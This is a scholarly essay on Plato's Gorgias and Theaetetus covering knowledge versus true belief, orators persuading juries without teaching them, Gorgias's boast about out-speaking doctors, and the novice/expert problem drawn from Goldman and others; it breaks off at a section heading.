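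As an example, Socrates asks whether anyone could be clever enough to adequately teach jurors the truth about a robbery or an assault they didn't see, in the short time the water clock allows. Theaetetus thinks not, but he thinks a speaker could persuade them. Now suppose the jurors are rightly persuaded about something a person can know only by having seen it, and reach a good verdict from what they have heard. They have a true belief but no knowledge. If true belief and knowledge were the same, even the best juror could never judge correctly without knowing (201b-c).

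Some translators say that these jurors decide by "hearsay", which makes the evidence sound worse than it has to be. Lewis (1981), in *Knowledge and the Eyewitness*, objects that Athenian law did not admit hearsay. He takes the Greek phrase to mean only that the jurors hear testimony about the event instead of seeing it. On this reading, they may have heard an honest witness who saw everything, and Socrates would still say they don't know what happened.

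The true-or-false test at *Gorgias* 454d cannot settle this kind of case. But it is not obvious why the jurors lack knowledge. In *Socrates and the Jury* (1980), the classicist Myles Burnyeat pointed out that Socrates gives two reasons why they lack it, and that these do not seem to fit together.

According to the remark about the clock, the jurors don't know because nobody had time to teach them, which suggests that they could have known with more time. But according to the remark about having seen the event, only someone who was there could know what happened. If so, the jurors still wouldn't know after a month-long trial, and there was no reason to mention the clock.

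The remark about eyewitnesses also has odd consequences, as Longworth explains in setting out Burnyeat's case. Suppose a juror knows that a witness knows who struck the first blow. Nobody can know something false, so the juror can work out that the person the witness names did strike it. He then seems to know this without having seen it. Avoiding that result requires the very implausible claim that nobody can know what an eyewitness knows, or even that the eyewitness knows it, without independent access to the same fact.

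Burnyeat suggested that Plato may have written the passage carelessly, or may have thought that a teacher with enough time could teach the jurors without giving them knowledge. Longworth objects to the second suggestion, arguing that Socrates tied teaching to knowledge only a few pages earlier (198b).

The philosopher Jonathan Barnes replied to Burnyeat in a paper with the same title. He described a view on which truths fall into "epistemic categories" according to how people can come to know them. A truth about an assault might be knowable only by seeing, and a theorem only by proof. The two remarks about the jury would then be consistent if the remark about the clock concerned things that people can learn in other ways. But Barnes seems to have found the restriction arbitrary, and he also recommended deleting the words about what only an eyewitness can know. He thought Socrates' argument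 against Theaetetus would be just as good without them.

Cutting the words creates problems of its own. Longworth points out that Socrates has already mentioned people who weren't at the scene, so the words are unlikely to be a single careless phrase. Without them, a juror could also know what happened simply by having been there. Lewis notes that the Athenians did not exclude jurors who already knew something about a case, so this was a real possibility.

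A more promising solution is to read the words narrowly, so that Socrates is saying that some facts, but not all, can be known only by eyewitnesses. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, compares the words to the statement that some illnesses are cured only by seeing a doctor, which implies that others are not. Lewis had noticed this reading earlier but thought the Greek allowed either interpretation. His caution seems right, since "The jurors heard about things that only an eyewitness can know" could describe one sort of past event or all of them.

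Even the narrow reading doesn't quite remove the difficulty, because Socrates applies both remarks to the same kind of fact. He says the clock leaves too little time to teach anyone the truth about a robbery or an assault, and he also says that only an eyewitness can know such a truth. Still, the contradiction is milder than Burnyeat made it out to be. Saying that a visitor can't reach an island on foot within an hour doesn't imply that the visitor could walk there in a week. Similarly, Socrates can mention the clock as one obstacle and the jurors' absence from the scene as another without implying that removing either would be enough.

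The remark about the clock matters more for the *Gorgias*, where Socrates says almost the same thing but does not mention eyewitnesses. The omission makes sense because Gorgias has said that rhetoric is about what is just and unjust. A bystander who saw one man hit another knows who hit whom, but seeing the blow does not settle whether it was justified, and he may be as unsure about that as any juror.

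### Knowledge as understanding

Burnyeat argued from the passage that modern philosophers misread Plato when they assume he wants to know what justifies a belief, because what Plato calls *episteme* is closer to understanding. On this view, the correctly convinced juror may have excellent evidence, but he cannot see how the facts fit together or why they are so.

The best support for this comes from the *Meno*, where working out the reason turns true opinion into knowledge. That account also explains why a speaker cannot give his audience knowledge just by telling them something. In a later paper that Longworth quotes, Burnyeat says that a pupil can learn on good authority that certain statements prove a theorem and still not see how they prove it. Seeing the connection is "something one can only do for oneself". If a speaker adds a reason for his claim, his audience may take his word for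 the reason as well.

This also helps with a problem the jury raises for Theaetetus's next proposal, that knowledge is true belief with an account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the jurors seem to be a counterexample here too if they have an account, and a competent litigant would certainly have given them one. But being able to repeat the prosecutor's account is not the same as understanding why something is so. The encyclopedia notes that the versions of "account" Socrates goes on to reject in the *Theaetetus* do not include the *Meno*'s, an account of why the belief is true.

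Plato's simplest examples are a problem for Burnyeat's view. Nawar objects that an eyewitness can see a robbery without understanding why it happened, and that the man who has walked to Larissa need not understand anything about the road. Yet Socrates treats both as people who know, and he uses them to make clear what knowledge is, so it would be strange if they turned out not to have it.

The word *episteme* does not settle the matter in Burnyeat's favour either. In his later essay *Episteme*, Burnyeat stresses that the word is Plato's most general noun for knowledge. He relies on a 1963 study by the linguist John Lyons, who collected and classified every use of Plato's main words for knowing. In many contexts *episteme* stands in for a more specialised word, such as the one for a craft, so translating it as "understanding" everywhere would be misleading. Burnyeat's view works better as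 a claim about what Plato thinks the best kind of knowledge requires. The London Review of Books essay *Doing Philosophy* describes that kind of knowledge in the *Republic* as requiring many years of demanding study and a grasp of a whole system of connected truths. Few carpenters or doctors would meet this standard, so it is higher than the one in the *Gorgias*.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a reason to believe something with the reason why it is so. In the geometry lesson they are the same. Counting the four halves shows the slave that the tilted square has an area of 8 and also explains why. In a robbery case they are different. If the stolen cup turns up in the defendant's house, the jurors have a reason to believe that he took it, but the cup doesn't explain why he did. Similarly, an eyewitness has the best possible reason to believe that the robbery happened, but perhaps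 no explanation of it.

Questions about right and wrong look more like geometry in this respect. If a killing was justified because the victim was about to kill someone else, that fact made it justified and should also be what convinces a juror. So a juror who correctly believes the killing was justified, but only because a good speaker said so, is missing much the same thing as a slave who has only heard that the answer is the diagonal. Working out the reason is therefore a better account of what knowledge adds in the *Gorgias* than in the jury example in the *Theaetetus*. This account assumes that there are such reasons about justice for a juror to find.

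### Who gets the credit

Nawar looks for something that eyewitnesses and people who have learnt a subject share but persuaded jurors lack. James Stramel, discussing the same passage, had suggested that a person could know either by seeing or by learning from a teacher, and that the jurors had done neither. Nawar objects that Stramel does not explain what these two ways of knowing have in common, which is the kind of question Socrates asks when someone offers him a list.

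His own answer is that people who know something get it right through an ability of their own. The witness used her eyes and her mind, and the pupil did the reasoning. But when an orator persuades a jury, the jurors believe what they do because of his skill. Nawar compares them to someone who believes there are eight planets until a hypnotist makes him believe there are fifteen. We would explain the new belief by the hypnotist's abilities, even though the victim had to be able to hear and understand him.

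Several passages in Plato support this. In the *Theaetetus*, orators make jurors believe whatever the orators want. In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates compares speechwriting for juries to charming snakes and scorpions (290a). In the *Ion*, he tells a performer of Homer's poetry that a divine power moves him as a magnet moves iron rings, so the god deserves the credit for what he says well. In the *Meno*, by contrast, Socrates says the slave will recover the knowledge from within himself (85d).

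The slave is a difficult example for Nawar, however, because Socrates says in the same sentence that he will come to know only through questions, without anyone having taught him. Longworth objects that this cannot show what happens when a teacher does teach someone, and that a pupil who was simply told the answer might be much more passive. One reply is that Plato uses "teach" in more than one way. Laidlaw-Johnson, in *A Combined Doctrine of Knowledge for Plato*, surveys Plato's remarks on education across the dialogues and concludes that teaching, for him, means preparing someone to recollect rather than passing on information. The slave would then have been taught in Plato's preferred sense, though not in the sense Socrates is denying. But Socrates does not talk this way in the *Gorgias*, where he readily says that an arithmetic teacher persuades the class.

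A juror who thinks carefully is a harder test for Nawar. Suppose a man is on trial for stealing a silver cup at night. A prosecution witness says he recognised the thief's face by moonlight. One juror remembers that it was the last night of the month, when there would have been almost no moonlight because Athenian months followed the moon, so he disregards the witness. He then considers the testimony of a neighbour who found the cup under the defendant's bed and has no reason to lie, and he notices that the defendant never explains how it got there. He votes guilty, and the defendant did in fact steal the cup.

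This juror has heard a persuasive speech, but he rejected part of what the prosecutor wanted him to believe and reached the right verdict through his own ability. Nawar accepts that, on a modern view, a juror who weighs evidence reaches the right verdict this way, but he argues that Plato sees jurors as a mob under the speaker's control. They cannot question the litigants or discuss the case with one another, so even intelligent jurors have little chance to use their judgement.

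That answer makes the jurors' ignorance depend on how badly they listen, but the *Theaetetus* is evidence against it. Socrates stipulates that his jurors have reached a good verdict, and he says that even "the best of jurymen" can be right without knowing. It is hard to see why he would mention the best jurors if he thought the speakers simply controlled every juror. The juror in the theft case could also use his judgement without asking any questions.

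Nawar can reply that getting something right by one's own ability is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. The careful juror could meet this condition and still not know. But then something else must explain why he doesn't know, and why the slave doesn't either. The slave has used his own ability throughout, and at 85c-d he still has only true opinions.

Longworth adds a case in which the difference lies entirely outside the listener. Two people listen with equal care to different speakers who say the same true thing, but only one speaker knows that it is true. Longworth thinks that only that speaker's listener comes to know it, although both listeners used their abilities equally well. Whether he is right depends on how people gain knowledge from what others tell them, but his example does show that whether a listener comes to know something depends on more than the listener's own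 effort.

We can keep part of Nawar's idea by asking what people would have believed had the truth been different. If the thief had been someone else, an eyewitness with a clear view would have seen someone else. If the slave had tried to make a square of area 8 on some other line, the area would have come out wrong, as it did with the side of 3. But a juror who believes whatever the orator wants would have voted guilty even if the defendant had been innocent. His belief is true only because the orator happened to want him to believe the truth. The careful juror is in between, since he would have caught some false stories and missed others. Being this easily misled is a real defect in the convinced person, even when a true verdict hides it, but it comes in degrees, and Plato writes as if knowledge did not.

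### Whether teaching is a kind of persuasion

In the *Gorgias* teachers persuade, while in the *Theaetetus* teaching is the alternative to persuading. Part of this difference is only wording. Nawar tries to reconcile the two dialogues by suggesting that the persuasion that gives knowledge in the *Gorgias* is a better sort that nobody currently practises. That can't be right, because Socrates' own example is the ordinary teaching of arithmetic (453e). But the dialogues may still differ over whether the teacher or the pupil does the work. When Socrates says that a teacher persuades, he treats the teacher as acting on the pupil, just as an orator acts on an audience. When he questions the slave in the *Meno*, he takes care to say that he is not putting anything into the slave's mind. Someone who thinks that pupils must work out the reason for themselves has grounds to stop calling teaching persuasion,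 but nothing in the *Gorgias* suggests that Socrates has this worry.

The *Timaeus*, a late dialogue about the origin of the universe, goes further. Its main speaker, Timaeus, says that understanding differs from true belief because understanding comes through teaching and true belief through persuasion (51d-e, which Nawar's article prints as 52e). His word for understanding is *nous*, not *episteme*. He adds that understanding always comes with a true account, that persuasion cannot change it, and that only the gods and a few people have it.

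These are substantial claims, and nothing Gorgias agrees to at 454d-e commits him to them. Knowledge that no speech could ever shift would fully meet the *Meno*'s requirement that knowledge be tied down, but it would be very rare. A confident colleague can sometimes talk a good doctor out of a correct diagnosis. By the standard of the *Timaeus*, that doctor never understood the case, though in the *Gorgias* Socrates counts doctors as people who know.

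## The orator and the doctor before people who do not know

Once Gorgias has agreed that orators convince juries without teaching them, Socrates asks what an orator could usefully advise a city about (455b-d). He says that when the Athenians meet to appoint a doctor or a shipbuilder, they have to choose the most skilful candidate and won't ask an orator to help. They will listen to master builders about walls and harbours, and to soldiers about choosing a general or occupying a position. That seems to leave orators only questions of right and wrong to advise on.

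Gorgias answers by pointing out that Athens owes its arsenals, walls and harbours to the advice of Themistocles, and partly to that of Pericles, and not to its craftsmen (455d-e). Socrates knows about Themistocles only by report, but he heard Pericles recommend the middle wall, which the Athenians built around 440 BCE as a third long wall between the city and the coast.

This example is weaker than it looks, because whether to build another wall depends on the city's money, its enemies and how far it means to rely on its fleet, and a master builder has no special knowledge of these. Pericles could persuade the Assembly to build the wall without contradicting any builder about how to build it. He may also have known a good deal about strategy, in which case we can learn little from his success about what an orator can do without knowledge. Socrates raises neither objection. He says the power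 of rhetoric now strikes him as almost supernatural (456a), and Gorgias takes this as a compliment and offers proof.

### The bedside and the Assembly

Gorgias says that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see patients who refused to take medicine or to let the doctor cut or cauterise them. When the doctor could not persuade them, Gorgias did, using no art except rhetoric (456b). He predicts that if an orator and a doctor went to any city and had to compete in speaking before the Assembly for the post of public physician, the doctor would have no chance and the city would appoint the orator, if he wanted the job (456b-c). Gorgias adds that the orator would also beat a member of any other profession, because he could speak more persuasively to a crowd on any subject.

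An orator out-persuades a doctor in both stories, but only at the bedside do the two men work together. There, the doctor has decided on the treatment, and Gorgias gets the patient to accept it. If the treatment is right, the patient benefits from medical knowledge with the help of someone who has none. In the Assembly, the orator takes the doctor's job, so the city pays a physician who can't treat patients.

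Gorgias's success with patients is weak evidence for his prediction about the Assembly. Greek surgeons worked without anaesthetics, so a patient who refuses the knife may be terrified even though he believes the operation would cure him. Gorgias then has to make him willing to go through with it, and he needn't know any medicine or pretend to, because the doctor is standing next to him. In the Assembly he would have to convince several thousand people that he, rather than the other candidate, can heal them. He also says he has made many such bedside visits, but the contest is hypothetical, and he names no city that ever appointed an orator as its doctor.

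### The boxer who hits his father

Straight after predicting that the orator would win, Gorgias says that orators should not use their skill against just anyone (456c-457c). Someone who has learnt boxing or fighting in armour has no right to hit his father or stab his friends. If he does, people should not hate or banish his trainer, who taught him the skill for fair use against enemies and wrongdoers. Similarly, an orator could rob doctors of their reputation, but he should not do so just because he can. If he misuses his art, people should punish him, not his teacher.

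By this standard, one of the two feats Gorgias has just boasted of is a misuse of his art. Taking a doctor's post by out-talking him in front of a crowd looks very like robbing doctors of their reputation, while helping a doctor with a frightened patient is fair use. Gorgias's own standard therefore makes a moral distinction between the two stories, though he offers both as evidence of how great his art is.

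In *Gorgias' Defense*, Barney finds two arguments in the speech. The first is an analogy with boxing, which is a competitive skill like rhetoric. Nobody blames boxing teachers for violent pupils, so nobody should blame teachers of rhetoric for pupils who misuse what they learn. The second argument is more direct. A teacher who passes on a skill for just use is not to blame if a pupil uses it unjustly, and teachers of rhetoric pass theirs on for just use.

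Barney thinks that both fail. Boxers hardly ever beat up their parents, which is why the picture is funny and why nobody blames the trainers. People misuse rhetoric often enough that Gorgias defends himself before anyone has accused him. Gorgias mentions nothing he does to get his pupils to use rhetoric justly. He says only that having the skill gives a pupil no reason to misuse it, and Barney answers this with an example from the *Republic*. Returning borrowed weapons to a friend who has gone mad gives the friend no new reason to hurt anyone, but it is still wrong.

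She also notices that the defence fits badly with what comes before it. Gorgias is talking in front of possible pupils, and he has been advertising the power to make slaves of doctors and take their jobs. A teacher who sells his course this way can hardly be sincere when he adds the warning, even if rhetoric does give people this power and he does teach it for just use.

The violent son may have reminded Athenians of Aristophanes' *Clouds*. In that play, as Barney points out, a young man learns clever speaking, beats his father and argues that the beating was just, and the father burns down the house of the teacher, Socrates. Murray (2001), in *Plato on Power, Moral Responsibility and the Alleged Neutrality of Gorgias' Art*, finds versions of Gorgias' defence in later writers on rhetoric, including Isocrates, Aristotle and Quintilian. Scholars have disagreed about whether the defence began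 with the historical Gorgias. E. R. Dodds thought it was probably his own position, while E. A. Havelock warned that Plato lets Gorgias say very little in the dialogue.

### How an orator can win without knowledge

When Socrates returns to the contest, he doesn't ask whether the orator would really win. He asks what it would mean if he did. The argument in Plato goes like this:

1. An orator can convince a crowd about any subject, by persuading and not by teaching (458e).
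2. On health, an orator will be more convincing than a doctor to a crowd (459a).
3. "To a crowd" means to people who do not know, since the orator will not be more convincing than the doctor to people who do (459a).
4. The doctor knows about health, and the orator, who is not a doctor, does not (459b).
5. So someone who does not know will be more convincing than someone who knows, to people who do not know (459b).
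6. The same holds for the orator and every other art (459b).
7. So an orator has no need to know the truth about these subjects. He needs only a device of persuasion that makes him seem, to people who do not know, to know more than those who know (459b-c).

Gorgias welcomes this result and asks whether it isn't very convenient to be a match for all the professionals after learning just one art (459c).

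Step 5 follows from the steps before it, but it depends on step 2, which only repeats the boast. Socrates acknowledges this by adding "supposing the orator to be more convincing than the doctor". Step 3 is a little hasty, because a crowd of several thousand Athenians would have included some doctors. But Socrates only needs to assume that most of the voters know no medicine, since the majority decides. An orator could also be a doctor, but Socrates gets Gorgias to set that possibility aside in step 4. When Gorgias accepts step 5, he says only that it follows "in this case". Socrates then extends it to every art without further argument, but Gorgias can't object, since he has already claimed that an orator would beat a member of any profession.

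In step 7 Socrates adds that the orator, who until then has only been more *convincing* than the doctor, also seems to *know more*. An orator can be convincing without seeming to know more, as Gorgias was when he convinced patients at the bedside without passing himself off as a better doctor than his brother. A speaker might also win over a crowd by frightening people, or by promising that his treatment won't hurt. He has to seem knowledgeable only when his audience is looking for someone who knows, as the citizens are when they meet to appoint a doctor.

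In step 7, Socrates claims only that an orator can succeed without knowing the subject of his speech, not that every orator is ignorant. The orator presumably still has to know other things, such as what his audience already believes and how doctors talk.

### Speakers who know and hearers who learn

Socrates concludes at 455a that orators do not teach their hearers, and at 459b-c that they do not need to know their subject. These conclusions are easily confused, but the first is about what happens to the hearers and the second is about the speaker, and neither implies the other. The short time that Socrates mentions at 455a would hinder a doctor, who does know his subject, as much as an orator.

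Josh Wilburn, who wrote the chapter on Gorgias in Shaw's guide, explains the orators' failure to teach partly by their ability to speak persuasively whether or not they are experts. That may well be true of many orators, but Socrates doesn't give this reason at 455a, and it would not explain why an expert also fails to teach a jury.

Since a speaker may or may not know the subject, and a hearer may come away taught or merely convinced, there are four combinations:

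| | Hearer taught | Hearer merely convinced |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker knows** | An arithmetic teacher and a child who follows the lesson | A doctor who wins the vote in the Assembly |
| **Speaker does not know** | Doubtful: someone who reads out a proof without following it | An orator who wins the vote in the Assembly |

The attentive child is the easy case, and the medical equivalent would be a young man who spends years as a doctor's apprentice. Suppose instead that the Assembly hears a doctor explain how he treats fevers and appoints him. The citizens have picked the right man, but they still know no medicine. What Socrates said about orators at 455a is therefore also true of this doctor, who has medical knowledge but has convinced his audience without teaching it to them.

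An orator who wins the post of doctor has convinced people who know no medicine without knowing any himself. Gorgias's bedside visits belong in the same box of the table, since he knows no medicine and the patient learns none. But the patient gets the treatment a doctor chose, while the city gets an orator posing as a doctor. What Gorgias tells the patient comes from his brother, who does know medicine, and if his brother had prescribed something else, Gorgias would have argued for that. Whether a speaker's advice depends on anybody's knowledge matters a great deal to the hearers, and we can't settle it by asking only whether the speaker knows.

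The remaining combination, in which an ignorant speaker teaches, may not exist. A man might read a geometrical proof aloud from a book without understanding it, while a listener follows every step and comes to know the theorem. If teaching is any persuasion that leaves the hearer with knowledge, the man has taught something he doesn't know. But it seems more natural to say that the author of the book taught the listener. Socrates offers another possible example in the *Theaetetus*, where he compares himself to a midwife too old to have children. He says that he has no wisdom of his own and that people who talk with him make fine discoveries, but he denies that they learn them from him (150c-d).

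In both examples the hearers can check the reasoning themselves, so the speaker's ignorance does them little harm, but the voters in Gorgias's contest can't check it.

### Whether the voters would choose the orator

Nobody in the conversation asks whether a crowd would prefer an orator to a doctor. Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue about self-control, contains an argument that it might. Socrates asks there whether someone who could recognise knowledge in general, but had no medical training, could tell a true doctor from a pretender (170d-171c). A doctor understands health and disease, so the examiner would have to question the candidate about those, and then judge whether what he said was true and what he did was right. Only someone who knew medicine could judge that. Socrates concludes that an expert can recognise only other experts in his own art.

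Socrates is testing a proposed definition of self-control there, not discussing elections. But if his conclusion is right, voters without medical training can judge the candidates by little except how they sound.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites this passage as an early statement of the modern problem of how a novice can reasonably choose between two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. He calls a statement *esoteric* if the novice cannot check it and *exoteric* if the novice can. Since experts argue largely from esoteric premises, a novice can seldom judge their arguments directly. But a novice can notice that one speaker answers every objection while the other never manages to, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of expertise. He warns against trusting a quick and smooth manner, because skilled debaters can have one without knowing the subject. In a note he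 adds that a trade in impressive manner flourished in the days of the sophists.

A novice can also look for other experts who agree, for credentials, and for signs of bias. None of these would help much in Gorgias's contest. Greek doctors had no licences. A candidate could name his teacher, but the voters would have to know whether the teacher was any good. Both candidates want the job, so both have a reason to exaggerate.

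Agreement is less useful than people tend to expect, and Goldman shows why with a short piece of probability theory. Suppose that one person, X, believes some claim. How far this should move a novice depends on how much likelier X is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false:

P(X believes it | it is true) ÷ P(X believes it | it is false)

If a second person, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply this by a similar ratio for Y:

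P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false)

If X is four times as likely to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false, the ratio for X is 4. If Y has judged the matter separately and equally well, the ratio for Y is also 4, and together they give 4 × 4 = 16. But if Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the ratio for Y are 1, and the total stays at 4. The total also stays at 4 if Y follows X only some of the time, as long as he is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

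Goldman is writing about rival experts, but the calculation also applies to a show of hands. A citizen who sees three thousand hands go up for the orator learns almost nothing about his medical skill if the voters all heard the same speech and had no other way of judging him.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic than Goldman. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are good debaters too, which is roughly what Gorgias says. He also thinks novices need expertise to apply most of Goldman's tests properly. For example, an outsider can find out that most climate scientists agree, but to judge critics' charge of groupthink, the outsider would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on one another's work.

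In Levy's view, people start with some people they trust and extend that trust to others, so they don't choose whom to believe at random. This means someone who already trusts the right people can go on to choose well, but it is little help to someone who has no idea whom to trust. Gorgias puts his voters in that position when he imagines an orator and a doctor who have both just arrived in the city.

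Plato's *Protagoras* seems to contradict Gorgias flatly. Socrates says there that the Athenian Assembly sends for builders when it discusses a building and for shipwrights when it discusses ships. If anyone else tries to advise them on these subjects, the citizens laugh at him and shout him down, however handsome, rich or well-born he is (319b-c). Socrates describes the same habit in the *Gorgias* when he says that the city looks for the most skilful person.

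These citizens clearly want to hear from experts, but they may not be good at recognizing them. They shout down a man they do not *regard* as a craftsman, however handsome or rich he is, but passing for a craftsman would help him. So the passage in the *Protagoras* is good evidence against an orator who admits that he has never studied medicine, but not against the orator Socrates describes at 459c, who can make people think that he knows more than the doctors.

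A doctor's results are a better safeguard. Much later in the *Gorgias*, Socrates imagines that he and Callicles are considering applying to be public physicians. He says they should first ask whether Socrates himself is healthy and whether he has ever cured anyone else, slave or free (514d-e). People who know no medicine can ask these questions and understand the answers.

Goldman explains that this works because a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric later. In 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to see whether there is one. Similarly, a sick man can't tell which of many drugs will cure him, but he and his family can see whether he gets better after taking the one the doctor chose. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can have. Track records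 also provide an answer to the *Charmides*, because the family can recognise a recovery without being able to judge the treatment by medical standards.

Still, a novice can easily misread a doctor's record. Goldman says that novices can see a treated patient recover faster than untreated ones, but this comparison is hard to make. Many patients recover whatever the doctor does, others die under excellent care, and a doctor who accepts only mild cases will look better than one who takes on hopeless ones. The record can also be hard to get. Goldman admits that jurors have no chance to look up an expert witness's past performance, and voters choosing between two strangers are in the same position, since any cures took place somewhere else.

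Gorgias's prediction is therefore believable for a single meeting where strangers make speeches, but much less so for a city where both men have lived for years. It is also more believable for doctors than for some of the other professionals he says an orator could beat. A man posing as a doctor might keep his post for some time by explaining away his patients' deaths, but a man posing as a shipwright would have trouble explaining why his ship sank in the harbour.

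### Whether people who know are safe from orators

In step 3 Gorgias concedes that an orator won't be more convincing than a doctor to people who know. The speeches of the historical Gorgias contain a similar idea, that speech can deceive people because they rely on opinion. In the *Defence of Palamedes*, Palamedes tells Odysseus that everyone has beliefs about everything, so merely believing him guilty makes Odysseus no wiser than anyone else (24).

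Gorgias gives three examples of how speech changes opinions in the *Encomium of Helen* (13). Astronomers replace one opinion with another, making incredible things seem true. In public contests, a single speech can sway a great crowd because the speaker wrote it skillfully, though not truthfully. And the quick arguments of philosophers show how easily people's beliefs change. The example of the crowd is very close to what the character Gorgias boasts of in Plato's dialogue. The example of the astronomers is more surprising because they presumably know something, yet Gorgias says they too only replace one opinion with another.

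Wilburn (2023), in *Gorgias on Knowledge and the Powerlessness of Logos*, reads these two speeches as showing that speech can change what people believe but not what they know. In his chapter in Shaw's guide, his examples are Helen, whose lover could not have persuaded her to leave for Troy if she had known how bitterly she would regret it, and the Athenians, whom Alcibiades could not have talked into the Sicilian expedition of 415 if they had known it would end in disaster.

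Both examples involve knowledge of the future, which nobody in Helen's position or in the Athenian Assembly could have had. Even Nicias, who spoke against the expedition, didn't know how it would end. A doctor's knowledge is more ordinary. It protects him from a good speaker in one sense, because he can't know that a patient has pleurisy and at the same time be convinced that the patient doesn't. But this is true almost by definition, since a doctor who became convinced of that would no longer count as knowing. A speech may still be able to make him stop knowing, as seems to happen when a colleague talks a doctor out of a correct diagnosis. A doctor who can go back over his reasons is harder to persuade, but a good speaker could probably still do it.

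Any protection that knowledge gives against persuasion is also limited to the subject a person knows. When the Assembly debates a harbour, the doctor is as ignorant as most of the people around him. Even someone who knows what he ought to do may let a speaker frighten him out of it, or may need a speaker to persuade him to do it, as Gorgias's patients perhaps did. In the *Encomium*, Gorgias says that fear can drive thought out of people's minds (17).

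Socrates says only that the orator won't be *more* convincing than the doctor to people who know. Both might convince such people, or neither might, so he doesn't need to assume that knowledge makes people immune to persuasion.

In another work, *On Not Being*, which survives only in two later paraphrases, Gorgias argues that nothing exists, that if anything did exist, nobody could know it, and that if anyone could know it, he could not communicate it to anyone else. He supports the last claim by saying that we see colours and hear sounds, but a speaker gives his hearer speech, which is different from the things he is speaking about. If Gorgias meant this, nobody has ever taught anyone anything by speaking, and nothing belongs in the "taught" column of the table.

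Gorgias probably did not mean his claim that speech can't communicate ideas. Barnes (2022), in *Gorgias on Speech and the Soul*, points out that anyone who communicates this claim through speech refutes himself. Barnes reads the work as a clever provocation that raises a real question about how words refer to things. He also quotes a line from the *Encomium* in which Gorgias says that telling people what they already know carries conviction but gives no pleasure (5). The Greek word for conviction there is *pistis*, so Gorgias applied the word to people who know. And even if words alone could not teach, an arithmetic teacher could still teach by putting seven pebbles on the table.

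Fountoulakis and Simos (2026), in *Gorgias’ Rhetorical Thought*, take *On Not Being* more seriously. They argue that its attack on being and knowledge undermines any stable truth, and that persuasion therefore works by forming and changing beliefs rather than by giving access to the truth. That view makes it hard to see what the doctor has that the orator lacks, and it is hard to reconcile with the contrast between knowledge and opinion that Palamedes relies on in his defence.

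### From health to justice

Socrates puts off the question whether an orator is a match for the professionals, and asks whether the orator is in the same position about justice as about health (459c-e). Perhaps he doesn't know what is just, noble or good either, and only seems to know it to people as ignorant as himself. Or perhaps a pupil has to know these things before he comes to Gorgias, or Gorgias teaches him them.

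Gorgias's reply, that a pupil who doesn't know them will learn them from him too (460a), makes justice an exception. An orator can do without any knowledge of medicine or shipbuilding, but he will know what is just. This does not conflict with his concession about juries at 455a, but it does conflict with the boxing defence, as Socrates goes on to show:

1. Every orator knows what is just, either beforehand or from Gorgias (460a).
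2. Someone who has learnt building is a builder, and the same goes for music and medicine (460b).
3. So someone who has learnt what is just is just (460b).
4. A just person does what is just and never wishes to do wrong (460b-c).
5. So an orator will never wish to do wrong (460c).
6. But Gorgias said that an orator might use his art unjustly, and that people should then blame him and not his teacher (460d).

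Most modern readers will object to step 3. Someone who learns to build becomes able to build, so someone who learns about justice should become able to tell just actions from unjust ones, but he need not want to do the just ones. A doctor knows better than most people how to poison someone, and his training doesn't guarantee that he never will. Socrates believes that people who really know what is right will do it, but he has not argued for that here.

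Barney reports that scholars disagree about how serious this is. John Cooper complains that Socrates has given Gorgias no reason to agree, while Dodds thought the idea was less foreign to ordinary Greeks than commentators tend to assume. Barney thinks Gorgias has a motive for agreeing. His boxing defence depended on the claim that he teaches rhetoric for just use, and he had said nothing to support it. If his pupils learn to be just as part of the course, the claim has some support. If they only learn what people call just and then do as they like, he is like a gun dealer who knows that his customers are planning a murder, a comparison Barney takes from Terence Irwin. So Gorgias could have escaped the contradiction by rejecting step 3, but he would have lost his best excuse for teaching such people.

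Barney traces the trouble to two ideas of rhetoric that Gorgias never separates. The first is that rhetoric is a means of getting power over other people and works on any subject. Gorgias wants to sell this kind of rhetoric, and he has it in mind when he predicts that an orator will beat a doctor. The second is that rhetoric is an expert knowledge of justice, which an orator uses on behalf of the community much as a doctor uses medicine. Gorgias wants to defend himself with this idea.

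At 461b Polus breaks in and protests that Gorgias agreed only because he was ashamed to say that he doesn't know what is just or can't teach it. Polus says nobody would admit to that in public. The *Meno* gives this some support, since Meno admires Gorgias for never promising to teach virtue and for laughing at people who do (95c).

If Polus is right and Gorgias takes back his promise, the contradiction disappears. The orator then only has to seem to know more about justice than those who know, just as he does with health. But when the Assembly chooses a doctor, the citizens could appoint a real doctor instead of the orator. Neither Socrates nor Gorgias names anyone who could take the doctor's place in a debate about what is just. In the *Protagoras*, the Athenians shout down amateurs on shipbuilding but listen to a carpenter or a merchant on how to govern the city (319d). Protagoras says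 this is because they think everyone has a share of justice.

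## Whether a crowd can be taught, and what rhetoric is for if it cannot

Socrates gives only one reason for thinking that orators don't teach, which is that nobody could instruct so many people in such important matters in a short time (455a). This reason combines three obstacles that are not equally serious: the size of the audience, the shortage of time and the importance of the subject.

### Numbers, time and subject

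A large audience does not by itself prevent teaching, and its size matters mainly because it uses up time. An arithmetic teacher with seven stones big enough for five hundred people to see could probably show most of them in a few minutes why seven is odd. The size of the audience becomes a problem when the hearers need individual questioning, as the slave in the *Meno* does. Even then, a teacher with unlimited time could question five hundred jurors one by one. At an hour each, he would finish in fifty ten-hour days.

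How much time a teacher needs depends on the subject. Passengers can learn in seconds that their ship is on fire, but Socrates presumably has in mind questions that are hard as well as important. Aristotle agrees in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that such teaching is slow. He says that intellectual virtue comes mostly from teaching and so needs experience and time, whereas moral virtue comes from habit (1103a). If judging what is just takes moral as well as intellectual virtue, even a long course of lectures might not be enough.

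Even if a single juror spent a year with a patient teacher, so that neither the crowd nor the lack of time was an obstacle, the subject would still be one if nobody knows what is just, because the teacher would have no knowledge to pass on. A year with a confident but mistaken teacher would only make the juror more sure of something false. Socrates thought something like this had happened to the men who tried him.

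### What Socrates told his own jury

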